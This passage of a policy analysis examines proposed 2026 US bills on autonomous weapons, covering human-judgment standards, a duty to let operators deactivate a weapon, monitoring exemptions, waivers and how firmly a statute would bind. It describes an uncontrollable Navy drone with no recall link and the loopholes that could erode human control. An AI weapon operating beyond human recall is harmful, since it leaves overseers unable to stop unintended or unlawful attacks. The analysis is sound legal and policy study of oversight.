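These levels measure danger and don't specify how much human judgment is required. A commander presumably already knows that a Level 2 munition could kill people if it goes wrong. The level doesn't show whether someone must approve each target, study the area before launch or keep a radio link. The bill could have attached a stricter duty to Level 2, but for weapons it doesn't, and both levels go through the same review.

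The definition is hard to apply to one of the bill's prohibitions, which bars autonomous weapons from using lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) found the same words in the committee's text. If an appropriate level is a category of risk, it is unclear what using force without incorporating one would mean. A court or a Pentagon lawyer would probably ignore the definition and read the phrase in its ordinary sense, which would bring back the uncertainty the definition was supposed to remove.

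The duty to let operators deactivate a weapon is much clearer. An inspector can check whether a drone has a working means of recall, but would struggle to measure whether its commander exercised enough judgment. The committee's requirements for records and monitoring data are also easier to check.

### The Navy's drone under the bill

Under the 2023 text, the three officials could approve the invented Navy drone, which searches a box of sea for missile boats and has no radio link after launch. The drone would fail the Coons–Reed bill's requirement that operators retain a way to disengage or deactivate a weapon that behaves in unintended or illegal ways, because nobody can do that without a radio link.

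The Navy's one other option would be the bill's exemption for a weapon that no operator continuously monitors. The Secretary must review the weapon and find it safer and more reliable for its purpose than approved alternatives under continuous supervision. The Secretary must then notify the congressional defence committees, and the exemption takes effect only if none of them objects within 30 days.

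The comparison is sensible because it would test the claim that an autonomous weapon can be more careful than the alternatives. But the Navy could argue that supervised drones are less reliable for the purpose because they are useless when the enemy is jamming radio signals. If the Secretary accepted that argument, almost any weapon built for use under jamming might qualify.

The committees' power to object is also legally doubtful. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a provision that let a single chamber of Congress overturn an executive decision, and a committee has a weaker claim to such a power than a whole chamber. An administration might therefore give notice, wait 30 days and ignore an objection. That would be politically risky, because the same committees write the Pentagon's budget and its annual defence bill.

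In a war, the Navy might want the drones before anyone had reviewed them. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate committee's text does not directly address the Deputy Secretary's power to waive the review, and say it is unclear whether that power would survive. A department normally cannot use its own policy to excuse itself from a statute, so the safer reading is that the Deputy Secretary could no longer waive anything the law required. Congress should settle the question in advance, because a lawyer answering it during a war will be under great pressure to find that the waiver power still exists.

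The Coons–Reed bill allows a waiver only for the updated legal review before fielding. The under secretary may temporarily waive that review "for longer than one year" during a conflict or for a compelling national interest. This may be a drafting error for "no longer than one year", since a temporary waiver would not normally have a minimum length. It is also odd that the bill lets legal review be waived, because that was the only check that could not be waived under the 2012 directive.

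### Rival approaches to human responsibility

Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would bar the department from fielding an autonomous weapon covered by the bill unless the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation certified it. The director would have to find that the weapon allowed for "ultimate human responsibility" and had passed safety and reliability tests. Any significant change to the weapon's software or surroundings would require new tests. The director would also have to publish testing standards online within 18 months.

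This would be a considerable change, because the director has no vote in the current review. But the office has lost much of its staff, and more certificates would mean more work. Without more staff, it would have to either delay weapons or certify them too easily.

The committee adopted substantial parts of Kelly's bill, including its central phrase. Worry about blame is part of the motivation. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told Small Wars Journal (2026) that Congress was responding to fears that autonomous weapons might kill civilians with no clear human decision-maker.

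Senator Adam Schiff's proposal, the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026), would cover semi-autonomous weapons, which the directive exempts from senior review. It would apply to any autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon that uses AI to generate, prioritise, recommend or engage targets, including one whose operator formally approves every target but relies on a computer to find them. The Secretary would have 90 days to write rules for a clear chain of command. It is less clear whether the bill would cover separate targeting software. It refers to weapon systems that use AI, so coverage would depend on whether the software counts as part of the weapon, a question already disputed under the directive.

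The House's *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would generally make any use of force with autonomous or AI-enabled weapons "subject to human command responsibility". Like the other proposals, it would make it easier to identify someone who must answer for an attack. But being responsible for an attack does not guarantee that the person thought carefully about it or could have stopped it. A ship's captain, for example, is responsible for what happens on board even while asleep. Rules about responsibility are therefore useful but not sufficient for people who want a human to control each attack.

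### How much more firmly would a law bind?

A statute would be much harder to change than the directive. Hegseth could not amend it, and the president could not order him to by memorandum. Weakening it would require a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or enough votes to override a veto. The NDAA lets lawmakers amend military law every year, often in a very long bill that few people read closely. But they would have to publish the new wording before it took effect, which the Pentagon does not have to do with its directive.

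A law would improve enforcement less. Congress could demand documents, hold hearings, send in its auditors or refuse to fund a weapon that didn't comply. But the Coons–Reed bill gives nobody a new right to sue, and a court would probably be reluctant to judge a military decision in wartime, so a civilian injured abroad would be in much the same position as before. The bill would also apply only to the Department of Defense, so it would still not cover the Central Intelligence Agency.

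How firmly a law would bind depends largely on how specific it is. A defense secretary who wanted more freedom would struggle to explain away a duty to keep targeting records or provide a means of recall. A law that only copied the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would be easier to get around, since the department would still decide what was appropriate in most cases. As the technology improved, the department could quietly accept less and less human judgment without any change to the law's wording.

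A specific legal requirement, such as continuous monitoring, might also suit the drones of 2026 but make little sense for those of 2036, or it might keep a safer weapon out of service. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could make detailed rules expire after a year or two, which would force lawmakers to reconsider them. That would reduce the risk of obsolete rules but sacrifice the durability that makes a statute attractive. If Congress then failed to agree on a replacement, the decision would return to the Secretary of Defense. Congress might do better to let the technical requirements expire but make the reporting duties and the ban on AI nuclear launch decisions permanent, since neither depends much on how good the technology becomes.
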